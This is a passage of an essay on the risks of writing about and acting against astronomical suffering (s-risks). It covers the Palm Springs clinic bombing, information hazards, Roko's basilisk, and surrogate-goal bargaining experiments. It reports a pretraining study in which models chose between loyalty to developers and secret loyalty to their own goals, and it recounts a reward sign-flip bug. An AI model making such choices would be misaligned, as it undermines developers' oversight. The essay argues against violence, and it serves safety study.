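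Researchers disagree about what promortalism means. Pozzoli describes it as permitting or even encouraging suicide while opposing harm to others. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, says promortalists think sentient beings should die sooner whether or not they choose to. The bombing violated the attacker's creed under Pozzoli's definition but could follow from it under Baumgartner's. The attacker wrote that death should preferably be peaceful, and he used "promortalism" and "efilism" interchangeably.

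Efilism has the closest ties to violence. Its Reddit group had rules against violent speech, but Pozzoli found that several prominent efilists had justified violence, played it down or openly called for it. Mosher denounced the bombing and told the Long Beach Post that he does not incite violence, but in an earlier video he had said that to make something go extinct, "You have to kill the generation."

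Suffering-focused ethics is much broader than efilism. Someone can give priority to preventing suffering and still have children, respect other people's wish to live, and hope that civilisation lasts. Strict negative utilitarianism comes closest to efilism because both imply that an empty world would contain nothing bad, which is the starting point of the world destruction argument. So the attacker was not simply misusing the label. But s-risk researchers who are strict negative utilitarians draw very different practical conclusions, and work on problems such as how AI systems bargain.

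### How far the ideas explain the attack

The attacker's beliefs explain his choice of target better than they explain why he turned to violence. Without antinatalist ideas, he would have had little reason to bomb a fertility clinic. But he also reported having borderline personality disorder, and he wrote that he had known for years he would not let himself live past his twenties. His best friend, who shared his views, had died the month before. Prosecutors charged her boyfriend with murder, and one prosecutor said the friend might have persuaded him to kill her.

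Levin thinks despair came first, and that an unstable and suicidal young man distorted an obscure philosophy to justify his own death. Read gives the ideas a larger role than Levin does, and describes a pattern in which distressed people argue online from utilitarian first principles until they arrive at violence.

Read compares the attacker with Ziz, the leader of a group that grew out of the rationalist community around LessWrong. He describes Ziz as a negative utilitarian whose militant veganism allegedly led to about half a dozen deaths. Ziz's case is socially closer to the s-risk field, because the rationalist community overlaps with AI safety. But Read links the deaths to veganism and doesn't suggest that pessimism about the long-term future played any part. He also warns that his cases are too isolated and too different from one another to count as a movement.

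Levin and Read could both be partly right. Despair may attract someone to bleak ideas, and the ideas may then turn a private wish to die into an attack on strangers. Officials have called attacks like this one "nihilistic", which obscures that possibility. ISD's *Hybrid Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* defines nihilistic violence as lacking any ideological motivation, but this attacker had an ideology and left a reading list for it.

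The attacker's views also differed from those of the readers Vollmer and colleagues worried about in the 2019 guidelines. Those readers expect the future of civilisation to be bad on balance, whereas he was angry about having been born and objected to life as it already is. A person with his views could want to end all life while believing that the future will be much better than the present.

### How often radical beliefs lead to violence

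Many early models of terrorism treated radicalisation as a series of steps ending in violence. In their review *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) point out that these models do little to explain why a few people move from belief to action while most do not.

McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) describe two separate pyramids in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*. The pyramid of opinion runs from neutrality to feeling morally obliged to commit violence for a cause, and the pyramid of action runs from doing nothing to terrorism. A person can be near the top of one and at the bottom of the other. Someone who merely expects a bad future may not be high on either, since that belief doesn't include approval of violence.

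In their summary of the model, written for START, an American consortium that studies terrorism, McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that "99 percent of those with radical ideas never act". McCauley explains in an article for ProSocial World that about 100,000 American Muslims think suicide attacks on civilians are often or sometimes justified in defence of Islam, while fewer than a thousand people are considered security threats. The estimate is rough, because being a suspect is different from being violent, and it may not apply to philosophical pessimism, since it comes from a political and religious conflict.

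Beliefs can still matter even if hardly anyone acts on them. In the systematic review *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, radical attitudes were among the factors most strongly related to radical behaviour, along with low self-control, a criminal history, radical friends and active engagement with radical media.

Both findings can be true. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 hold a radical belief, and ten of them commit violence, as do ten of the other 99,000. Then 99 per cent of believers never act, but a believer is 99 times as likely to act as anyone else. These figures still wouldn't show that the belief caused the violence, since people with violent friends and little self-control might be more likely to adopt the belief.

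There is some evidence about the second step, the rejection of moral limits. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* covers 40 countries and examines twelve factors that an earlier meta-analysis had linked with willingness to use violence for a cause. One of them is moral neutralisation, in which people excuse themselves from moral rules they would otherwise accept. The correlations in that meta-analysis ranged from 0.33 to 0.52, so each factor alone accounted for about 11 to 27 per cent of the variation in willingness. The link with moral neutralisation supports the worry about naive unilateralism more directly than it supports the worry about pessimism.

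The most useful studies compare violent and peaceful people who share a cause, and they are rare. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, who compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals in Canada and four European countries. Both groups felt excluded from society to some degree and distrusted the government. The peaceful radicals were more likely to have attended university, held a job and taken part in protests, while the terrorists had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam. The samples are small, and the researchers profiled the terrorists from court records and news reports. But if pessimists resemble these radicals, a crude video may be more dangerous than a long essay that takes thought to follow.

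McCauley and Moskalenko identify a type of lone attacker they call "caring-compelled", someone who feels the suffering of others intensely and feels personally obliged to respond. This gives the s-risk field a particular reason to be careful, because a movement devoted to preventing suffering probably attracts more than its share of intensely caring people, though almost none of them will ever hurt anyone.

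The rarity of such violence would also be less reassuring if technology ever let a single person kill billions, because even one willing person in a million would be too many. Émile Torres has listed the kinds of people who might destroy the world if they had the means, including apocalyptic religious believers, radical environmentalists and negative utilitarians. We can't tell from this list how many people would actually do it.

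### Why violence defeats the aim of reducing suffering

Suffering-focused writers condemn such violence first because it is wrong. Vollmer and colleagues write that common-sense morality forbids it because it violates people's rights and directly harms them. People can give priority to suffering and still accept that principle. The likely results of violence are a separate argument against it for anyone who has already rejected the principle.

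Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a one in a million chance of ending all future suffering, and that a failed attempt would cause fear and conflict that raise expected future suffering by one part in 100,000. The expected harm is then about ten times the expected benefit. When success is this unlikely, an attempt increases expected suffering even if failure makes the world only slightly worse.

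A large attack could easily do that much damage, because conflict, fanaticism and vengeful leaders are themselves risk factors for s-risks.

The harm from lost cooperation could be even larger. If peaceful work on s-risks would have cut expected suffering by one part in 10,000, and an attack in its name made that work half as effective, the loss would be one part in 20,000, which is fifty times the attacker's chance of success.

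A weakness of this reasoning is that a fanatic can use different numbers, such as a 50 per cent chance of success, and get a different answer. But because of the unilateralist's curse, anyone who calculates that mass killing would reduce suffering should distrust the calculation.

The Palm Springs attack did badly even by the attacker's standards. It destroyed no embryos, because the clinic stored them elsewhere. Mosher complained that it had "put the entire subject in jeopardy", and Reddit blocked the efilism group. The attacker did win publicity for his ideas, but Levin feared that this would expose unstable young people to the ideas and lead more young people to kill themselves, which anyone who wants less suffering would count as a further harm.

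Research on protest gives more reason to expect a backlash. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Nittle, 2021) reports on six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff about movements such as animal rights. Extreme tactics made people identify less with the cause, even people who belonged to the group the activists represented. For example, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that the activists had blocked a clinic entrance. Participants judged the tactics immoral, so they felt less sympathy for the activists.

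These experiments dealt with tactics such as blockades, so they don't measure the response to a bombing. The researchers also allow for exceptions, such as uprisings against repressive regimes. But an attack on patients and doctors is very different from such an uprising, and s-risk research has no mass following that would help it withstand a loss of support.

People who favour extreme tactics may also misjudge how the public will react. In a pilot study with 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally expected it to increase popular support.

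### How much caution the evidence supports

We can infer very little from one attack about how often such attacks will happen. Efilism appeared in the late 2000s, and a senior FBI official called the bombing the first violence the bureau had seen from the antinatalist movement. If we count one attack in sixteen years and assume a constant rate, the average could plausibly be anywhere from one attack every three years to one every six hundred.

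The number of attacks linked to efilism is also uncertain. The attacker's reading list included transcripts of videos attributed to the Sandy Hook school shooter of 2012, in which the speaker expresses support for efilists. Nobody has established that the shooter made the videos, and Pozzoli thinks he showed little interest in promoting an ideology. It is also unclear how many people hold efilist or similar views, so nobody can work out how dangerous the average believer is.

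To learn whether pessimism causes violence, researchers would need to compare pessimists with people who are equally lonely, impulsive or suicidal but don't share their beliefs. They could also randomly assign participants to read different essays about the future and measure whether the bleaker ones increased approval of violence. There appears to be no published study of either kind about s-risk writing.

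Some caution is reasonable for now, because the belief that life is bad helped shape at least one attack. But approval of violence and a willingness to exempt oneself from moral rules seem much more closely linked to violent action than pessimism about the future is. Writers will probably prevent more harm by arguing against violence and naive unilateralism than by hiding how bad they expect the future to be. A clear public rule against violence could also help, since McCauley and Moskalenko, in their 2026 chapter, treat people's perceptions of mass opinion as something that can discourage political violence.

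Avoiding the subject may also be dangerous, because when careful writers do so, the people drawn to it are left with whoever is still willing to discuss it. The Palm Springs attacker complained at length that social media companies were censoring efilism, and he presented the bombing as a way to get it noticed. His excuse deserves little trust, and deleting other people's posts is different from choosing not to write about a subject.

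Pessimistic writing about the future may endanger its readers more than anyone else. The attacker and his alleged accomplice both died by suicide, and the attacker's best friend may have sought her own death. The 2019 guidelines focus on violence against others. Writers who follow their advice to imagine the least sophisticated reader should also imagine a suicidal one. They could at least explain that a bleak view of the future is no reason to die and say where to find help.

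## Whether publishing on worst cases makes them more likely

Writing about worst cases could do harm even if no reader turns violent. An extortionist or a cruel ruler might find it useful, and AI systems might pick up bad behaviour from it during training. Such dangers are usually called information hazards, a term from Bostrom's (2011) *Information Hazards* for risks that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

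An information hazard is a risk of harm, not a certainty. *What are information hazards?*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, explains that a text can be an information hazard and never hurt anyone, or hurt some people and still do more good than harm. The group also advises against applying the label to an entire field such as biology. The same advice seems right for s-risk research, where some texts are much riskier than others.

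### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be dangerous. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing more attention to an idea that is already known.

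Drawing attention to a way of doing harm can be dangerous because there are too many ways for anyone to investigate them all. An attacker who can look into only ten of a thousand possible schemes has a 1 per cent chance of finding the worst one. If somebody publishes a list of the twenty worst, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The same list would help people who want to prevent the harm, so publishing it makes sense only if they can do more with it than the attacker can.

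A general warning that powerful actors could use suffering as a threat adds little danger, because the idea is as old as hostage-taking. The danger grows if an author works out which threats would be most effective, and against whom. Bostrom notes that blackmail works only if the victim knows about it. People who announce that they would give up almost anything to prevent extreme suffering also tell a blackmailer whom to approach and what to threaten. But complete secrecy would weaken defences against blackmail, because a policy of never giving in deters only people who have heard of it. Research on preventing threats between AI systems also has to reach the developers who would use it.

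Accounts of what cruel actors could do with new technology are mostly attention hazards. Nobody knows how to build a digital mind that suffers, so these accounts contain hardly any dangerous data, and science fiction writers published the general idea long ago. Cruel rulers can already imagine such uses but lack the technology. However, an essay can stay online for decades, and a future reader may have the technology. Bostrom also warns that vivid wording can provoke harmful states of mind that dry prose would not, which supports the advice in the 2019 guidelines to use graphic descriptions sparingly.

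The field's experiments on language models may come closest to a data hazard, because someone could already use detailed instructions for making a model spiteful. But AI developers need to know what makes models spiteful, so withholding the instructions from everyone would be a mistake.

### Ten researchers and one harmful text

Even careful people can publish too much when each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this "unilateralist's curse" mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If *N* people each have an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

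Suppose ten researchers think of the same harmful text, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes, even if none of them is reckless or selfish. With thirty researchers, the chance would be 96 per cent.

Consulting other people greatly changes the result. The table compares four rules, assuming that people also misjudge a useful text as harmful one time in ten and that their errors are independent.

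| Rule | Chance a harmful text appears | Chance a useful text never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish alone | 65% | Under 0.001% |
| Each author needs the consent of a different outside reviewer | 10% | Under 0.001% |
| At least six of the ten must approve | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must approve | Under 0.001% | 65% |

The last rule fails because it lets any one person block a good text. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

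The table makes the rule of requiring one outside reviewer look better than it is, for two reasons. First, a useful idea may occur to only one person, and letting a reviewer refuse publication then raises the chance of losing it from 10 to 19 per cent. Second, reviewers may share the author's blind spots. If they would approve half of the harmful texts that authors wrongly think are safe, the chance that one is published is 40 per cent, not 10. This is a serious worry in a field where the same few names recur, so a reviewer from outside the author's circle is more useful than several close colleagues.

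When an author can't consult anyone without spreading a dangerous idea, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining that everyone else has thought of it and decided to keep quiet. In one of their models, initiatives are worth nothing on average, and people's errors are as large as the real differences between initiatives. If only one person can act, they should go ahead when their estimate of the value is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if four can, at least 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect everyone who acts alone, because people who allow for their own fallibility are already more cautious.

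There are good objections to making deference a general rule. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials with access to them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds that people already face strong pressure to conform, including the threat of losing funding and promotion.

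A commenter on that essay objected that, in its model, everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to achieve it. This problem matters even more here because people who study the long-term future also disagree about how much suffering counts. A vote among them may correct errors, or it may just let the majority silence the minority. Another commenter advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". That is sensible, but publishing an argument is partly a way of thinking, since authors often learn from strangers what is wrong with their ideas.

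### Roko's basilisk

The best-known attempt to suppress an idea about future suffering went badly wrong. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that an otherwise benevolent AI might punish people who knew about the risks facing humanity but did not give all their spare money to reduce them. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* describes the argument and what followed in detail.

Punishing people afterwards can't change what they did. Roko addressed this with unusual theories of rational choice, in which two agents can influence each other's decisions by predicting them, even if one doesn't exist yet. A person who could predict the AI accurately enough would have a reason to obey it now, and this would give the AI a reason to carry out the threat later. Only people who had thought about the AI could predict it this way, so reading the argument would supposedly put someone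 in danger. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko intended it as a reason not to build that kind of AI.

Other users mostly rejected it. Once the AI existed, torturing people for past decisions would waste resources. Nobody knows enough about any future AI to make the threat work, and people can make blackmail pointless by resolving to ignore it.

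Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, responded by calling Roko an idiot. He then deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and the users could not easily correct them on the site. RationalWiki, which had misunderstood the argument, became the main source on it. By 2014 the basilisk had appeared in the webcomic xkcd and in a Slate article that called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

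Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko's argument was right. He had feared that some unknown variant might work, and saw no benefit in exposing anyone to it. Roko had reported that one person was having terrible nightmares about the idea. If a text has no benefits, even a small risk is a good reason to remove it. But Yudkowsky didn't foresee how much attention an angry public ban would attract. A private request to withdraw the post might have worked better, though some people had already read it.

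Bostrom's 2011 paper likewise argues that secrets have a special allure and that an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The basilisk shows how suppression can fail, but not how often it does. Failures can become famous, while a post that a moderator quietly removed may have disappeared for good. The Alignment Forum calls the episode isolated and unusual. The case is much better evidence against loudly censoring something already public than against deciding not to publish in the first place.

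### Claims that help make themselves true

A warning can also do harm by making bad behaviour seem normal. Peters (2023), in *Science Communication and the Problematic Impact of Descriptive Norms*, argues that scientists do this more often than they realise. People tend to copy what they think others commonly do, so claiming that a bad behaviour is widespread may spread it further.

In one experiment that Peters cites, Californian households that learned they used less electricity than their neighbours began using more. In another, people who heard that the vast majority of people stereotype others then stereotyped more. A meta-analysis of 297 studies found that beliefs about what others do directly influence behaviour, generally more strongly than beliefs about what people ought to do. Peters accepts that the effect doesn't appear everywhere, and that the benefits of stating a discouraging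 truth may outweigh the effect.

Most s-risk scenarios are unlikely to have this effect because they concern technologies and societies that don't exist yet, so readers have no current behavior to conform to. Claims about people today are more likely to have it. If a campaigner keeps saying that nobody cares about animals or digital minds, readers may conclude that indifference is normal. People at an AI company who hear that all its rivals ignore safety may feel excused from trying.

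Peters proposes that scientists should consider in advance whether a claim could have this effect, and that they could word it more narrowly. Suppose a researcher asked five AI companies what they would do if a model showed signs of distress, and three had no policy. "Three of the five companies we asked had no policy" is more accurate than "AI companies don't care about digital suffering", and companies without a policy can learn from it that two of their competitors have one.

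### What AI models learn from writing about AI

The same worry applies to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, including stories about murderous robots and research papers on how AI could deceive people. A model that has learned from this text how an AI behaves might behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of the idea. The researchers trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of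 artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 two-choice questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts about AI safety. In one question, the model had to design its successor and choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not in the other, so the researchers could test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

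| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI lowered the share of bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, which is good evidence that what people write about AI affects these models. But the filter removed novels, news and research alike, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from warnings about worst cases. Adding the documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, and none in new situations.

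Developers normally train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. After this further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose initial training included text about good behaviour chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Even the model whose initial training included extra text about bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. But when they added the harmful documents only near the end of the initial training, some of the damage lasted.

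It is hard to know what this means for the largest AI models. The test models were far less capable than the leading ones, each question allowed only two answers, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher whose writing helped inspire the experiment, calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

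The s-risk field's contribution is probably tiny. Even if the field had published ten million words about malicious AI, the documents that Tice and colleagues added would contain about 400 times as many words in total. Nobody has tested the effect of s-risk writing in particular. A worried author can try to keep a page out of training data by blocking the programs that collect it, though no method is foolproof.

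Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered doing something harmful and then chose not to. Authors can therefore write scenarios that discuss a danger and also show an AI handling it well. They shouldn't exaggerate how likely the good ending is, because human readers will want to know the real odds.

### Deciding what to publish

It seems reasonable to publish most writing on s-risks normally. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is "no response", because the benefits of information are so large and ignorance has its own dangers. General arguments about why s-risks matter, and criticism of proposed measures, rarely give a malicious person anything new. Rankings of the most effective threats and detailed instructions for producing malicious AI deserve much more care.

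Researchers can often make an argument while describing worst cases only in the abstract. For example, an author doesn't need to list the most effective threats to argue that AI systems should never carry out threats. Leaving out details does little harm unless the argument depends on them. If it does, outside critics can't check the argument properly, and its flaws may go unnoticed.

Another option is to publish remedies before describing the dangers they address. Similarly, computer security researchers often report a flaw privately and describe it in public only after the developer has fixed it. This approach suits experiments on current AI models, because companies can change how they train those models. It works less well for distant scenarios, since a remedy may be decades away and researchers can't stay silent until then. A careful reader can also learn a good deal about a danger from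 its published remedy.

Review by others seems to have worked in larger fields. In mid-1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. After two studies in the early 2000s raised fears about biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. Bostrom and colleagues think both arrangements may have reduced the unilateralist's curse. The s-risk field has no journal or conference with that much authority, so authors have to find reviewers themselves.

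Private circulation, which the Effective Altruism Foundation recommended in 2019, allows some discussion to continue and may make it franker. Bostrom cites research finding that members of the committee that sets American interest rates voiced less dissent after it began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings.

But a private document has far fewer critics. Suppose a proposed measure has a flaw that one reader in a hundred would notice. The chance that at least one reader spots it is 18 per cent if twenty people read a private draft, and 95 per cent if 300 people read a public version. For a measure that might backfire, losing that scrutiny could easily matter more than the small chance that publishing gives somebody a bad idea.

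Secrecy also wastes effort, because several researchers might each spend months on an approach that someone else has already abandoned. And it may not keep an idea hidden for long, because other people can think of it too. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He resolved to tell nobody, but scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which by this account set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

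The people who control a secret may also have their own reasons to keep it. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status and power, so insiders come to see publication as dangerous. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine had a similar complaint in the late 1970s. They worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it because they believed secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without proper scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of unilateral action. The problem is difficult because the staff may have been right about the elite, and publishing may still have helped more countries build the bomb.

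In s-risk research, the people who judge whether a text is too dangerous to publish may also employ or fund its author. They could reduce suspicion by publishing their criteria, naming the people who apply them, and setting a date to reconsider each decision. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which leaves much of its research unpublished, could report each year how many papers it has held back and the general reasons, without describing the papers.

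## Whether measures against s-risks could increase them

A text about s-risks can be safe to publish and still recommend a measure that increases suffering. Each of the field's main measures could backfire. Researchers have tested a few of these possibilities on language models, but for the rest they have only arguments and analogies.

### AI alignment and near misses

Alignment research could prevent some s-risks by keeping AI systems under human control. But DiGiovanni doubts that more alignment work would reliably reduce s-risks, partly because of near misses.

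An AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips would not pursue suffering for its own sake, and neither would systems with most other possible goals. A system trained on human values has to represent what people hate as well as what they want. A small mistake in how it uses that knowledge could lead to a much worse outcome than if it had no such knowledge.

In an essay for the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two examples of near misses. In one, an AI system represents human values perfectly, but an error puts a minus sign in front of them, so the system tries to create whatever people would find worst. In the other, people ask for a universe full of happy minds, but the system misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illnesses. The misunderstanding would probably cause much less suffering than the sign error, because the system would not be trying to make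 anyone suffer.

Researchers at OpenAI once made a sign error of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a model trained to write text that people would rate highly, with a penalty to keep it close to natural language. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model wrote fluent text optimized for the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

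The raters correctly gave bad text low ratings, but this made the model's output worse because the low ratings taught it to write more text of that kind. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop the training, like the cord that workers on a Toyota production line can pull. The episode is good evidence that sign errors can happen in real AI training. It is little evidence of how likely one would be in a powerful system. The developers of such a system would presumably check for sign errors, but they might not get a second chance if they missed one.

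Even a very small rise in the probability of a near miss can cancel the benefit of alignment research. Suppose that failed alignment leads to 10 units of suffering, success to 1 unit, and a near miss to 1,000. Research that moves one percentage point of probability from failure to success prevents an expected 0.01 × (10 − 1) = 0.09 units of suffering. But each percentage point it moves from failure to a near miss adds an expected 0.01 × (1,000 − 10) = 9.9 units. Moving about 0.009 percentage points, or one chance in 11,000, to a near miss would therefore cancel the benefit.

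The answer depends heavily on how bad the near miss is.

| Suffering in a near miss | Rise in its probability that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 20 units | 0.9 percentage points |
| 100 units | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1,000 units | 0.009 percentage points |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a near miss to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so we can't use the calculation to determine whether alignment research is harmful. If the research instead makes a near miss 0.009 percentage points less likely, its benefit doubles.

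Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as alignment improves. With no alignment research, an AI system's values would be too far from human values for a near miss, and with perfect research they would be exactly right. Nobody knows whether we have passed the point of greatest risk. It is also unclear whether near misses are worse overall than ordinary failures. A system with slightly wrong values might still refuse to simulate torture, whereas a paperclip maximiser would do so whenever it was useful.

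For these reasons, working to prevent near misses makes more sense than arguing for more or less alignment research in general. Developers could have independent teams specify an AI system's goals and compare the results, or use computer memory that corrects its own errors. These precautions should catch a stray minus sign, but they might miss a mistaken idea of happiness that all the teams shared.

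Successful alignment could also lead to an s-risk. A cruel ruler could use a perfectly obedient AI system, and ordinary people might use one to spread life through space without preventing the suffering in it. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful systems with society's present values could make its moral failings permanent. A system aligned a few centuries ago, for instance, might have protected slavery.

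### Moral circle expansion

Moral circle expansion is meant to address this problem. If powerful people and AI systems cared enough about every being that can suffer, they would try to prevent s-risks of every kind. But concern for a group of beings does not always reduce their suffering.

People who value digital minds may want to create more of them. Suppose an indifferent society would create 1 trillion digital workers, 10 per cent of them miserable. Suppose a more caring society would create 100 trillion because it values their lives, and would keep the miserable share to 1 per cent. The caring society would treat its digital minds far better on average, but 1 trillion of them would be miserable instead of 100 billion.

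Wider moral concern could also make a near miss worse. If an AI system learned to promote insect welfare and a sign error then reversed its goal, it might fill the universe with tormented insects. Tomasik makes a similar point about cows, which have about 3 billion neurons to a human's 85 billion. If the computing power needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, a system could simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Someone who thinks a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a human's would then consider a universe of miserable cows almost three times as bad as one of miserable humans.

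Tomasik takes this reasoning further with a deliberately crude calculation. If the future is likely to contain only a millionth of the suffering it could contain, suffering could increase far more than it could decrease. A chance of more than one in a million that an AI system's values get reversed would then outweigh all the good that opposition to suffering could do. Tomasik doesn't draw a firm conclusion from this, and one weakness of the argument is that ordinary human values already include a hatred of torture. Reversing them would be horrific even if nobody had campaigned against suffering, so the campaign is responsible only for whatever harm it adds.

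Campaigning for digital minds could also give extortionists an easy way to put pressure on governments. A threat to torture a million digital minds has no effect on a government that thinks software can't suffer, but it could work on one that campaigners have persuaded otherwise. Caring about digital minds is still better than ignoring them, since an indifferent government might make them suffer for its own convenience. But campaigners should consider how a government they persuade would respond to such threats.

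Attempts to reduce suffering can also backfire without advanced technology. In some Buddhist traditions, people release captive animals as an act of mercy. This has become a business in which hunters trap birds to sell for release and sometimes catch them again. These birds would have been better off if the buyers hadn't cared about them, though Tomasik expects that concern for animals still reduces suffering overall.

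The Center for Reducing Suffering also worries about backlash, and asks whether it is too early to campaign on behalf of artificial minds. If the public finds a campaign ridiculous, the subject could be harder to raise later, when it may be urgent. The experiments on extreme protest tactics give some support to this worry, but they measured immediate reactions to activists, not the lasting reputation of an idea.

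DiGiovanni's safeguard is to encourage moral reflection that open-minded people with different values would welcome. Campaigners can also ask for protection from suffering without claiming that it is good to create more minds. This should reduce the danger of overpopulation, but not the danger from threats. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether people who come to care about digital minds want more of them to exist, although a survey could easily include the question.

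### Surrogate goals

Work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on conflict between AI systems offers a possible defence against threats, called surrogate goals. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working there, and Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. A business dispute between two fictional people, Alice and Bob, illustrates the idea.

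1. Bob gives his AI agent a surrogate goal, which is to stop Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent treats this as exactly as important as stopping her from spending $100 on adverts that attack Bob's business.
2. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market. She would normally threaten to run the adverts, but now she can threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in.
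3. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed.

Suppose the agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats, and the adverts would cost Bob $1,000. Bob's expected loss from carried-out threats falls from $400 to nothing, and Alice does no worse. In the cases that concern s-risk researchers, the original threat might be to torture digital minds.

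Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burnt money, or she will go back to making threats about adverts. She also needs a reason to switch, since both threats work equally well. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats about adverts. But if Alice doesn't understand surrogate goals and makes those threats anyway, Bob may suffer because he changed how his agent handles a real threat.

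*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted a model to respond to the threat to burn money just as it had originally responded to the ordinary one.

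Just explaining surrogate goals to the model worked poorly. Training it further on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate requests. The model first decided whether a text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original, so that knowing the threat was harmless couldn't influence its response.

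The researchers also checked whether models began to worry about burning money when nobody was making threats. An agent would be a poor negotiator if it wasted Bob's time objecting to artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 situations without threats, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while further training changed them by about 9. The simple explanation changed them by more than 10 points when models answered without reasoning first.

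These results are promising, but no opponent in the experiments chose which threat to make, so they don't show whether a real extortionist would switch to threatening to burn money. The models could only give in or refuse, and they included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind current systems. More capable models may follow the instructions better, but they may also respond to threats in more complicated ways that have no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money.

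### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change that should leave nobody worse off however the parties would otherwise have bargained. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the general idea with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

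Before playing, the drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices at the same time. They also make binding promises about what they will do after each result. If both write "dare", for example, they use a lottery that makes them crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12. The table gives the payoffs, with driver 1's first.

| Choices (driver 1, driver 2) | Original game | Paper game |
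|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
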